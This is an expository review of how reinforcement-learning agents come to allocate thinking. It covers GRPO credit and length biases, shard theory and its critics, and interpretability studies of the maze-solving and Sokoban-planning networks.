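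If the untrained policy had moved left in both thought states, switching would have been worth 0 and training would not have reinforced it. The agent would instead have learned to move right one position at a time. If the policy had already moved right by default, switching would only have wasted a step. Thinking emerges here because the starting policy contains a good sub-policy that it doesn't use by default.

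Policy iteration calculates the value of every action, but in practice a policy learns only from the actions it tries. Hanna and Corrado extended their analysis to this case for deterministic problems in which the only reward comes from reaching a goal. Suppose the default thought state leads to the goal with probability at least *p*₀, the other thought state leads there with probability at least *p*₁, and the untrained policy switches from the default to the other with probability at least *p*c. Thinking then lowers a bound on how hard the problem is to learn if *p*c × *p*₁ > *p*₀. With *p*₀ = 0.01 and *p*₁ = 0.5, a policy that switches 10% of the time meets the condition (0.05 > 0.01), but one that switches 1% of the time does not (0.005 < 0.01).

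### Tests on language models and in a small grid

Hanna and Corrado tested whether open language models have better thought states available, as Theorem 5 requires. They gave 11 models 1,000 different sums of five four-digit numbers. In one condition, the model had to give the total immediately. In the other, they added the correct partial sums to the prompt, so that only the last addition remained. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 7.2% without the partial sums and from 28.5% to 96.1% with them. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 95.2%.

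So these models do better when they start from a better thought state. The experiment doesn't show that they would reach such a state on their own, because the researchers wrote the thoughts and did no reinforcement learning afterwards.

The second experiment did include learning. An agent on a 5 × 5 grid could move or output one of three letters, which had no effect on the grid. Hanna and Corrado first trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a player that had a 25% chance of picking a new letter at each step. The player headed for the bottom right corner if its letter was A and the top left corner if it was B. The trained network wandered between the corners, and outputting a letter made it more likely to head for the matching corner. The researchers then rewarded the network only for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left, a task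 it had never practised.

The pretrained agent that could output letters learned much faster than the others. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, with or without letters. A pretrained agent that could not output letters did learn, but slowly. Moves could also act as triggers. For instance, after two or three steps down in a row, the network tended to continue to the bottom right corner. The pretrained agent with letters took thought actions about 30% of the time at first and about 15% by the end, which is roughly two per episode. When Hanna and Corrado watched a trained agent, it output A, went to the bottom right, output B, and went to the top left.

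These thoughts remained at the end of the experiment, although by Proposition 4 the true optimum would not include them. The behaviour looks like a learned thinking policy in which reaching the first corner is the cue for B. Hanna and Corrado didn't examine the network's activations to check this.

### What reasoning models could already do

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a language model trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model that had only learned to continue text. It became known for stopping to re-examine its own work. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the base model 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote remarks such as "wait" and checked its work, although many people had thought that the training created this skill. R1-Zero re-examined its work more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate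 when it did.

A closer parallel to the corridor comes from the Qwen3 family of models. In thinking mode, they write a long reasoning trace before answering, and in non-thinking mode, the prompt supplies an empty trace. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three of these models in non-thinking mode. The largest improved from 17% to 43% on 90 competition problems, while its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Before this training, the same model scored 74% in thinking mode.

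Zhu and colleagues suspected that training had partly switched the thinking mode back on. They identified a small part of the activations that distinguishes the two modes and replaced it with the original model's values while the trained model was writing. This removed 75% of the improvement. When they exaggerated the change training had made to the weights, the model began writing the marker that closes a reasoning trace in up to 51% of its responses, although it had never opened one. Most of this model's gain therefore seems to have come from thinking it could already do.

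Reinforcement learning may never teach a useful action that the starting policy rarely tries. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest. If the key fails twice, the better choice is to switch to another tool. When the games in the training data showed this switch in 1 of every 23 such decisions, the models learned it through reinforcement learning in 9 of 10 runs that used small groups of attempts. When the games showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, the models learned it in none of 90 runs, and training made the switch even rarer because it kept rewarding the key. With four to eight times as much training, the models learned the 1-in-232 switch in 15 of 20 runs.

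The best predictor of success was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. About 35 such groups gave even odds of success, though that number is specific to this game and training recipe. The experiments tested outward actions in models of at most 85 million parameters. The same limit should apply to thoughts, because an algorithm that learns from samples can't reinforce a thought that never appears in them.

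### Credit for every token

Policy iteration gives each thought its own value, but the usual training of reasoning models does not. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several attempts at the same question and typically scores each one 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The advantage of an attempt is

*A* = (*R* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

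where *R* is its score. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, and every token in an attempt has the same advantage. If one attempt in four is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token in the correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the other three has −0.58.

Useless steps in a successful attempt thus get the same credit as useful ones. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes an agent that completed a purchase on a simulated shopping site in 13 steps. Five of those steps re-selected product options it had already chosen, and GRPO reinforced them as strongly as the purchase itself. A pointless check in the middle of a correct proof also gets as much credit as the necessary steps.

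Over many attempts these errors partly cancel. A detour that makes no difference to success will also appear in failed attempts, so the updates for and against it average out to roughly zero, and training doesn't remove it either. Under Hanna and Corrado's discount, each useless thought would reduce the return, whereas a reward for correctness alone is the same however long the reasoning takes.

In *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many useless steps remain after reinforcement learning. They had language models label which earlier steps each step in a solution relied on, and counted a step as a dead end if no chain of these links connected it to the final answer. In a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, between 23.7% and 29.1% of steps were dead ends before reinforcement learning, depending on which model did the labelling. After training with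 GRPO, the range was 19.5% to 25.3%. Solutions shortened from 12.7 steps to 9.3, but the proportion of dead ends fell only slightly.

Zhou and colleagues then gave more credit to steps that later reasoning relied on and that made the correct answer more probable. Dead ends fell to between 5.4% and 5.7% of steps, solutions averaged 4.3 steps, and accuracy rose on all four benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the dependence scores among the steps of each solution, responses stayed about as short but average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.1%, so unequal credit alone did not produce the earlier result.

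Some of those dead ends may have been worth exploring. Zhou and colleagues score a step by how later reasoning used it, but its VOC depends on what the thinker could have expected beforehand. In the earlier example where option B was worth 8 + *x* + *y*, checking *x* was a good decision even though it usually left the planner's choice unchanged.

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, measured usefulness differently, by masking one passage of reasoning at a time and recording how much the probability of the final answer fell. Of 13,737 passages, 10.9% were critical by their threshold, and 3.5% were distractors whose removal made the answer more probable. Giving more credit to important passages raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points in three models, although by the end of training the gain was statistically significant in only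 one. Reversing this, so that unimportant passages got the most credit, lowered accuracy in all three. Masking probably misses some of a passage's value, because it leaves in place any later text that the passage led to.

### Longer reasoning that serves no purpose

The training objective can also favour long reasoning for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. GRPO divides each attempt's update by the number of tokens in the attempt, so it penalises a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. With the advantages above, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a push of −0.0058 per token, and one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00058. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones, which get a stronger positive push per token.

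Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small model with the standard objective and with a version that divides by neither the length nor the standard deviation. Under the standard objective, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was improving more slowly. The corrected version largely prevented this and made wrong answers substantially shorter without harming performance. The team also found that all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, an older algorithm, divide by length, although the algorithm's formula does not. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model that learned from both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one that learned from correct responses only, as the explanation predicts.

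Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it matters little in GRPO, because the pushes from correct and incorrect attempts roughly balance, and that it matters more in GSPO, a related algorithm. In *R²PO* (2026), which tested a model early in training on 100 school mathematics questions, GRPO lengthened wrong answers only from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at about 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a large difference in length between wrong and correct answers after GRPO training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Such a difference alone is weak evidence, since hard questions lead to both long answers and mistakes. Liu and colleagues' experiment is more informative because they changed only the objective.

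To someone who only counts tokens, this bias can make a model appear to judge when thinking is worthwhile. Most attempts at a hard question fail, so an objective that penalizes long failures less than short ones trains the model to write more on hard questions, even if the extra text never helps. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes this pattern, with low accuracy leading to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones.

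### What the trained policy keeps

At five moves from the goal in the corridor, the first update compares values of 0 for moving left, 0 for moving right and 0.590 for thinking. It stores only the action with the highest value. The new policy is a table with one action for each combination of position and thought state, and the agent looks up its next action without using the three values. If the goal moved to the left-hand end after this update, the agent's old default of moving left would succeed, but the agent would still switch its thought state and walk right until further training changed the table.

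Policy iteration calculates the value of each thought during training, whereas GRPO and the algorithm in the grid experiment score whole attempts and adjust the probability of whatever the attempts contained. With these two algorithms, a thought's value affects the policy only through many comparisons between attempts that included it and attempts that did not.

Other methods do estimate these values, as the deep Q-network in Callaway and colleagues' experiments did. A network trained with GRPO could also learn to estimate them internally, because training reinforces any mechanism that leads to successful attempts. One estimate that works on many questions might also take less capacity than a separate cue for each.

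In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles, a learned response could spread far beyond what training directly reinforced. Of 210 runs, 138 did not learn to switch tools for any of the nine types of obstacle, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and only 19 learned to switch for some but not all. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a certain type of obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned something like "after the usual tool fails, try the other one". That rule is much more general than a habit tied to one chest, but the model can follow it without estimating what switching is worth. Shard theory starts from the idea that reinforcement builds such context-triggered tendencies, and its proponents looked for them inside a network that had learned to solve mazes.

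## Shard theory and the maze-solving network

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two AI alignment researchers, proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people come to have values, and they expect agents trained by reinforcement learning to develop in a similar way. A shard is a computation, shaped by past reinforcement, that becomes active in certain contexts and influences decisions. The behaviour of an agent made of shards depends on which shards are active and how strong they are, rather than on reasoning from a single goal.

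### How a shard learns to call up a thought

Turner and Pope's main example is a baby who likes juice. A sweet taste triggers the baby's innate reward circuitry, and the reward strengthens whatever led to the taste. At first, the result is only a reflex to grab and drink any juice in view. Later, the baby has a rough model of the room and knows there is juice behind it. If it happens to turn around, it sees the juice and the reflex takes over. The reward then also strengthens turning around when juice is behind it. After many such episodes, the shard responds to juice in the baby's model of the world, even when no juice is in view.

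The baby's brain also learns to plan, and active shards influence the planner, which Turner and Pope call bidding. When the juice shard is active, it makes the planner more likely to settle on plans that should lead to juice. The shard only repeats what worked before and does not plan. If remembering the taste of juice has often led to a plan that ended in juice, reinforcement makes the brain more likely to recall that taste at similar moments. If the baby has never tried some other way of drawing the planner's attention to juice, the shard is no more likely to produce it than any random action.

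Recalling the memory is a thought, and the baby doesn't need to predict that it will help. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who has summarized and criticized the theory, points out that shards may also bid for the agent to spend more or less time thinking about an action. A shopper might keep comparing prices because a shard formed by past bargains favours more comparison, and stop when a shard for getting home becomes stronger.

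Kaj Sotala had earlier described a similar process in his model of the mind as a set of competing subsystems. If a person's anger has often caused harm, reinforcement may favour a rule that makes them feel confused whenever they are about to get angry. The person has only learned to replace one mental state with another, but it can look as though part of the mind is planning to keep the anger out.

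### Turner's argument about reward

Turner argues that reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to change an agent, and that many researchers misunderstand this when they assume an agent trained by reinforcement learning will try to get as much reward as possible. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends", none of which is about reward. In Turner's view, an agent would most directly become a reward-seeker if it already made decisions for the sake of reward, which training could then strengthen.

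The same reasoning applies to thoughts. An agent that has learned to check its sums may do so because checking sums led to reward in training, without expecting this particular check to help.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that this selection favours many other things equally. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people don't mainly try to do that.

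Chan thinks this reply gets weaker as training covers more tasks, because fewer things coincide with reward on all of them. An agent that pursues an imperfect substitute for reward should then do worse than one that pursues reward directly. A similar argument would favour explicit metareasoning, since a rule such as "check long sums" helps in arithmetic but not in chess. Turner accepts that training on a wide range of tasks could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts in many ways at once, but notes that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

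Turner limited his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which use reward to adjust the probabilities of a policy's actions directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2025, Turner also revised his view of language models, saying he had overlooked that a model could learn to think about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and that reinforcement learning may well strengthen such thoughts. Text also contains a lot of advice about when to double-check an answer and when to stop deliberating. A language model may therefore start reinforcement learning with some ability to reason about the worth of its thoughts, which a network trained only on mazes would have to learn from scratch.

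### What shard theory predicts about thinking

Shard theory does not specify what form bids take, how the planner works, or how it combines the bids. The following predictions are for the simplest version, in which shards determine what the agent thinks about and nothing compares the worth of different thoughts.

In the cost test, the agent should keep thinking the same thoughts after the penalty for thinking rises, until more training weakens them. It may still respond to a visible clock if deciding quickly worked better in training when a clock was present. In the stakes test, it should respond to familiar signs of danger, but not to a higher penalty for mistakes if no familiar sign accompanies the change.

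The result of the goal-change test could depend on what the experimenter changes. A baby who learns that a juice carton is empty should stop planning to reach it, because its model of the world no longer predicts any juice. If the baby is full, the shard may keep bringing juice to mind, unless hunger was part of the context that activates it. So an agent made of shards could adapt to new facts but have trouble adapting when the outcome loses its value. This fits Morris and colleagues' dinner experiment, in which well-liked but unsuitable foods kept coming to mind.

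In unfamiliar situations, superficial resemblances should trigger an agent's thoughts. A shampoo bottle shaped like a juice bottle should make the baby think of juice. A useful thought that has never been rewarded should occur only by chance. Researchers who looked inside the agent should find signals that detect familiar contexts and trigger particular thoughts, but no estimate of how valuable a thought would be.

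Nearly all of this would be true of any learned thinking policy. Shard theory adds the possibility of conflict, because an agent with several shards of similar strength may waver. Chan's example is a baby who keeps switching between an interesting adult and a bottle of juice. A reasoner might waver between two approaches to a problem in the same way. An ideal planner also switches between options when it learns something new, so switching back and forth without new information would be better evidence of competing shards.

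### Byrnes's account of how thoughts survive

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts without knowledge, and a largely innate steering subsystem. In his account, the brain keeps or drops each thought according to a learned valuation. He describes disgust similarly, as when someone announces that he is about to lick his armpit and a listener may feel disgusted by the thought. Byrnes believes the reaction is innate but that people learn which thoughts set it off, through something like an extra output attached to their model of the world.

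In Byrnes's account, the brain has a learned, running estimate of each thought's value, which the simplest kind of shard lacks. This brings the account closer to explicit metareasoning, but the estimate may measure how appealing a thought is rather than how useful it is. In the earlier example with options A and B, a valuation that favours attractive prospects would keep the agent thinking about A, although only studying B could improve its choice. A person who fears that she is ill may push away the thought of a medical test because it is unpleasant, although the result would change what she should do.

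Learning could narrow this gap. If thinking about unpleasant possibilities has led to good outcomes, the brain may come to value such thoughts more highly. To tell the effect of an option's attractiveness from that of the value of computation, an experimenter could make an option more attractive while ensuring that further study of it can't affect the choice. A thinker guided by the value of computation would not study the option any more than before.

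### A network with two goals

The maze experiments looked for shards that influence where an agent goes, which are easier to study than shards that influence its thoughts. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. Turner supervised the project.

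The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which detect the same patterns in every part of an image. At each step, it receives a 64 × 64 pixel image of the whole maze and either moves in one of four directions or does nothing. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO, a policy gradient method, on 100,000 randomly generated mazes over 200 million steps. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze, so heading for the cheese and heading for the top right corner earned the same reward.

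Mini and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes went towards the corner instead, and sometimes reached neither. To find out what made the difference, they analysed 5,239 mazes that had a decision square, where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. They left out mazes with the cheese in its old region.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the top right corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. As each distance increased, the mouse became less likely to go for the cheese. Its choice of goal therefore depended on the layout of the maze,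 as one would expect from shard theory.

Such dependence alone is weak evidence for shards. A rational agent that isn't sure whether cheese or the corner produced its past rewards would also go for the cheese when it is only a few steps away, since a quick attempt delays the alternative very little. A dependence on straight-line distance would be stronger evidence, because that distance should hardly matter to an efficient agent once the number of steps is known. If the cheese is just behind a wall, the agent still has to go all the way around. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance still helped to predict the mouse's choice after they accounted for the number of steps, and concluded that the sight of nearby cheese triggers the pursuit.

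This effect is small, however. Removing the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues were more confident about the effect of the number of steps. They also briefly analyzed 13 networks, including the one they studied, trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes. More steps predicted less pursuit of the cheese in all 13, but greater straight-line distance did so in only nine.

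### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues next looked for the part of the network that represents the cheese. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze (32,768 activations in all). By looking at the grids, the researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was.

Mini and colleagues tested this reading with activation patching, copying the contents of the 11 channels from one maze into another. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the copy changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it did so in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information. The difference was smaller on a second measure, the average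 change in the probabilities of all moves across the maze, which was 1.26% for cheese in a random place and 0.88% for cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledged that this result was weaker than they would expect if their description of the channels were entirely accurate.

Directly setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5 often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze, even when the cheese was somewhere else. The edit worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the target, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

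To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated how strongly the network favoured each step of the direct route to a target. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the *n* correct moves, the score is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are not success rates. A mouse that made the correct move with probability 0.695 at every step would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time, although it might still arrive after detours. Placing real cheese at the target produced higher scores than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not identified.

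Another edit used the difference between the network's activations with the cheese present and with it absent. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at decision squares in 100 mazes. Adding it had no effect. The researchers built a similar edit for the top right corner by changing the maze so that the mouse could get farther up. Adding this edit made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. Subtracting the cheese edit while adding the corner edit produced both effects.

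These experiments identify causes of the mouse's choices between destinations, but this network could not have shown how an agent allocates thinking time. It passes each picture through the same layers once before acting, so it does the same amount of computation in a plain corridor as at a difficult fork. If it does nothing for a step, it repeats the same calculation at the next one, because it has no memory and the picture stays the same. The network might still devote its fixed computation to different parts of different mazes, but Mini and colleagues did not test this.

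### Whether the network contains shards

Chan objected that shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. He suggested small reinforcement learning agents like this one as a place to start. Turner later described the maze results as evidence that real systems develop several shards, each tied to particular situations.

The 11 channels are a doubtful example of a shard, though, because they may only record where the cheese is, which differs from being disposed to seek it. Subtracting the cheese edit often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which supports this simpler reading. If the edit represented how strongly the mouse pursues the cheese, adding it should have strengthened the pursuit, but it did not. The corner edit is a better candidate. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and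 that the edit raises this priority, but subtracting the edit failed to lower it. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, a small follow-up on activation patterns related to this network, presents its observations as starting points for further work, not as conclusive evidence.

Chan also argues that it is too easy to describe an agent as a collection of parts. Anyone can split a perfectly rational agent's policy into fragments, such as "take an umbrella when it rains" and "leave it when it's dry", even though the agent has only one goal. Shard theory makes the stronger claim that different parts favour different outcomes. That claim is testable where shards would lead an agent to do something that no single sensible goal explains. The best example from the maze is the effect of straight-line distance, which is small and varies between networks. The comparable evidence for thoughts would be an agent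 that continues a line of thought after it has stopped being useful, while the agent's other behaviour shows that it has registered the change.

Turner and Pope also say little about how reflexes develop into planning. Their account begins with simple rules for grabbing juice and ends with shards that influence a planner. They suggest that a baby first learns rules such as "if this movement should bring juice into view, make it", using predictions that its brain has already learned to make, but Turner concedes that a substantial gap remains. This transition is the most important part of the theory for explaining how an agent chooses its thoughts, because an agent that uses predictions to choose its movements might learn to use them to choose its thoughts as well.

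Shard theorists themselves expect some shards to become more strategic and take control. A shard for staying healthy might steer a person away from a sweet shop, so the shard for sweets never activates and gets no further reinforcement. Chan gives a toy model in which each shard has a score, and the agent follows a shard with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If two shards each score 1, the agent follows each half the time, but if reinforcement raises the strategic shard's score to 4, the agent follows it about 95% of the time. Chan agrees that agents should become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, but he thinks shards might merge instead of competing for control. Either way, thinking that began as triggered habits could come to serve a few lasting goals, and the simple predictions above would then hold best early in training.

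Thane Ruthenis takes this further, developing an idea from John Wentworth. He expects training in sufficiently complex environments to produce general-purpose search, a compact procedure that uses the agent's model of the world to plan for any goal it is given. His example is a camper who feels alarmed by a crunching noise at night without knowing why. Once she notices the pattern, she can plan around it, for instance by not camping beside a waterfall that would drown out such noises. If she then realizes that the alarm protects her from ambush, she can work out that she should also watch for unfamiliar smells. Ruthenis thinks an advanced agent would repeat this process, inferring goals from its habits and broader goals from those, until it had a single goal to pursue everywhere.

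An agent that examined its habits of thought in this way could discover what they are useful for and begin to choose thoughts by their usefulness. Explicit metareasoning could thus develop from shards. Ruthenis expects a practical agent to keep its shards for speed and use search for planning and for situations where the old habits no longer work.

Turner agrees that search can emerge, but he expects shards to continue to control it. A person who values both ice cream and diamonds can use the same planning ability to get either, without combining the two into one goal. He thinks Ruthenis relies too much on which designs would score well in training, when the question is whether training could reach them step by step. Ruthenis answers that he did try to reason from the small changes training makes.

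The maze network can't settle this disagreement. Turner argues that it had enough capacity for its task, because a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training. But he considers search very awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks, so finding no search here would be little evidence about other designs. One critic offered even odds that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would produce an agent that reached the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. Turner said that would somewhat surprise him. Even if the agent succeeded, it might only have learned a better cue, since DreamerV3 performs no built-in tree search when it acts. A network has more room for search if it has a memory and can run the same layers repeatedly before it moves. Researchers have found learned planning in a network of this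 kind that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

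## A Sokoban-playing network that plans and delays acting

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. The network in this section plans its pushes in advance, and researchers have worked out much of how it does so. It sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, which gives it more time to compute.

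### The game, the network and the reward

Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in 2019 and argued from its behaviour that it plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own 1.29-million-parameter version and published it for others to study.

Each level is a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent can move up, down, left or right but can't choose to stand still. Every step subtracts 0.1 from its reward. Putting a box on a target earns 1, taking one off loses 1, and finishing the level earns 10. Training used model-free reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels for about 2 billion steps, so the network never received the rules of the game or a search program. It solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium ones, which are levels that an earlier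 trained network had failed to solve.

The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Researchers call each run a tick. Each layer's memory has 32 channels (96 in total), and each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the level. Unlike the maze network, the Sokoban network carries information from one step to the next, so a wasted step gives it three more ticks to work on its plan.

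### How a plan takes shape

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, inspected all 96 channels of this network and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, hold its plan. Most stand for one direction of movement, and some combine several. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square. A planned route is a chain of such values, in which each square points to the next.

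The network starts these chains at the boxes, the targets and the agent. It then extends them with kernels, which are small sets of weights that it applies at every square. One kind of kernel takes a planned push to the right and activates the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Another kind works backward from a target, activating squares from which a box could reach it. When a chain from a box meets a chain from a target, the route is complete. These kernels capture how each push changes a box's position, which the network had to learn from reward alone.

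Chains can also turn, but the weights for turning are much smaller than those for going straight. In one 20 × 20 level that the researchers designed, a chain growing back from the target reached a fork. It continued straight, turned when it met a wall, and then ran into another wall. The network produces negative activation at walls, and the kernels that extend a plan also spread this negative activation back along the chain. As the dead-end branch faded, the other branch grew and met the chain from the box.

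To test this explanation, the researchers changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when a planned square was fading next to a negative one. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and 48.9% for channels that hold imminent moves. They suggest the second figure is lower partly because negative values have other uses in the channels for imminent moves.

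If two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, their channels inhibit each other, and the stronger one soon suppresses the weaker one. In a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down, both were active at first and the network settled on going down. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. Plans for later moves don't inhibit each other this way because the network keeps them in separate long-term channels. Two boxes can therefore pass through the same square in different directions, and the second box's direction moves into a short-term channel after the first box has gone.

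To turn its plan into a move, the network copies the box routes into channels for the agent's movement, shifted by one square so that the agent stands behind the box. It finds a route from the agent to the box in a similar way. Other channels then extract the next move. The network erases the completed part of the plan as the agent carries it out.

This is an unusually detailed account of how a network settles which possibilities to develop. The network applies the same kernels to the whole board at once, so it can extend routes for several boxes without delaying any of them, and much of its work requires no choice between thoughts. It does have to choose at forks and where routes compete for a square, and the relative strength of the activations determines the choice. At the fork in the 20 × 20 level, the straight branch was stronger because of the fixed weights for going straight. The network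 did not first estimate whether exploring that branch was more likely to improve its decision.

### Evidence that the plan guides the moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a separately trained network of the same design. They trained probes to predict, from the activations at each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the picture of the level, so they were using something the network had computed.

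The researchers then used the probes to change the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route and edited the activations to favour the long one. With edits to the agent's own route, the agent took the longer way and solved the level in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded much less often, for example in 4.1% of cases for box routes in the last layer.

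These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Editing the activations to change a box's direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. In many of the failures, the edit called for a push that would obviously have ruined the level, and the network avoided it. When the researchers forced a poor plan and then stopped interfering, the network usually worked out a better one.

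Interventions on individual channels were more effective. In a test of 10,000 moves, Taufeeque and colleagues found that editing the box-movement channels changed the move as intended 86.3% of the time, and editing the channels that extract the next move did so about 99% of the time. Editing the agent-movement channels worked only 53.2% of the time, partly because the test included moves where the agent pushes a box, and those channels have no effect then.

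The researchers also tested which channels need memory. At each step, they replaced a group of channels with the values the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. This removed anything the channels had built up over many steps but kept their short-term calculations. Replacing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while replacing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried replacing 37 random path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. The path channels evidently hold most of the plan, although the others contribute something.

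The researchers could not label 21 of the channels or explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square can also change which plan the network chooses, even when the best plan stays the same. However, they found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points, so the method is not specific to one training run.

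### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes returns to where it started without moving a box. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a level in which the agent begins by pacing around as if "buying time". When the researchers gave it extra time to compute before its first move, it took a more direct path to the solution.

A two-step cycle of pacing subtracts 0.2 from the training reward and delays every later reward. The training algorithm discounted rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a finishing bonus of 10 is worth 10 × 0.97³⁰ = 4.01 when it is 30 steps away and 3.77 after a two-step delay. Counting only this bonus and the penalty for the cycle, an agent with an 80% chance of solving the level should pace only if doing so raises that chance to at least 90%. The true threshold is somewhat lower, because an agent that fails keeps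 losing 0.1 per step until time runs out.

Taufeeque and colleagues held the agent still at the start of each level while the network kept running. Six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%. Extra computation can help this much when a single wrong push would ruin the level. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without it. The network was taking an easy early reward before it had found a plan for the whole level.

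The researchers then recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels to see whether the agent paces for the same reason. Most cycles began in the first five steps, when the plan is least developed. On hard levels, they also compared steps in cycles with the same steps in episodes where the agent was not pacing at that point. They measured plan quality with the F1 score, which combines the fraction of the probe's predicted box moves that were correct with the fraction of actual box moves that it predicted.

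| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan quality at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Improvement in quality per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

So the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and its plan improves about 60% faster while it paces. But both comparisons have possible confounds. The researchers matched the steps by time but not by level, so the agent may pace more because the level is harder. A poor plan also has more room to improve, which could explain some of the faster improvement. And the score measures how well the plan matches what the agent later did, so a plan that correctly predicts a mistake still scores highly.

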